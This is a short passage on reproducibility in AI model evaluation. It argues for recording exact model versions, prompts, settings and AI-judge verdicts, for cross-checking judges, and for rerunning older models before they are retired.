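Companies also sometimes update a model without changing its name, so a report that mentions only "GPT" or "Claude" doesn't identify what the team tested. The report should give the exact version, the date, the prompts, the settings and the harness.

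The same applies to AI judges. *Auditing Semantic and Relational Reliability in Open-Vocabulary Human-Object Interaction Evaluation* (2026) uses a language model to help score systems that describe images. It records the judge's version, prompts, settings and verdicts, so anyone can recalculate the scores after the model is no longer available. Recalculating the scores checks the arithmetic but not whether the verdicts were sound, so the evaluation also repeats some of the judgments with other model families, other prompts and a different input order.

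Saved files help less when people interact with the model, as in a Turing test or an uplift trial. For these studies, an open-weight model is the safest point of comparison.

Evaluators also need older models when they change a test. When METR moved its time-horizon tests to new software and added tasks, it reran models under the new setup, which OpenAI cites as good practice. Evaluators can rerun a model only while it is still available, so they must do this before the retirement date its company has announced.
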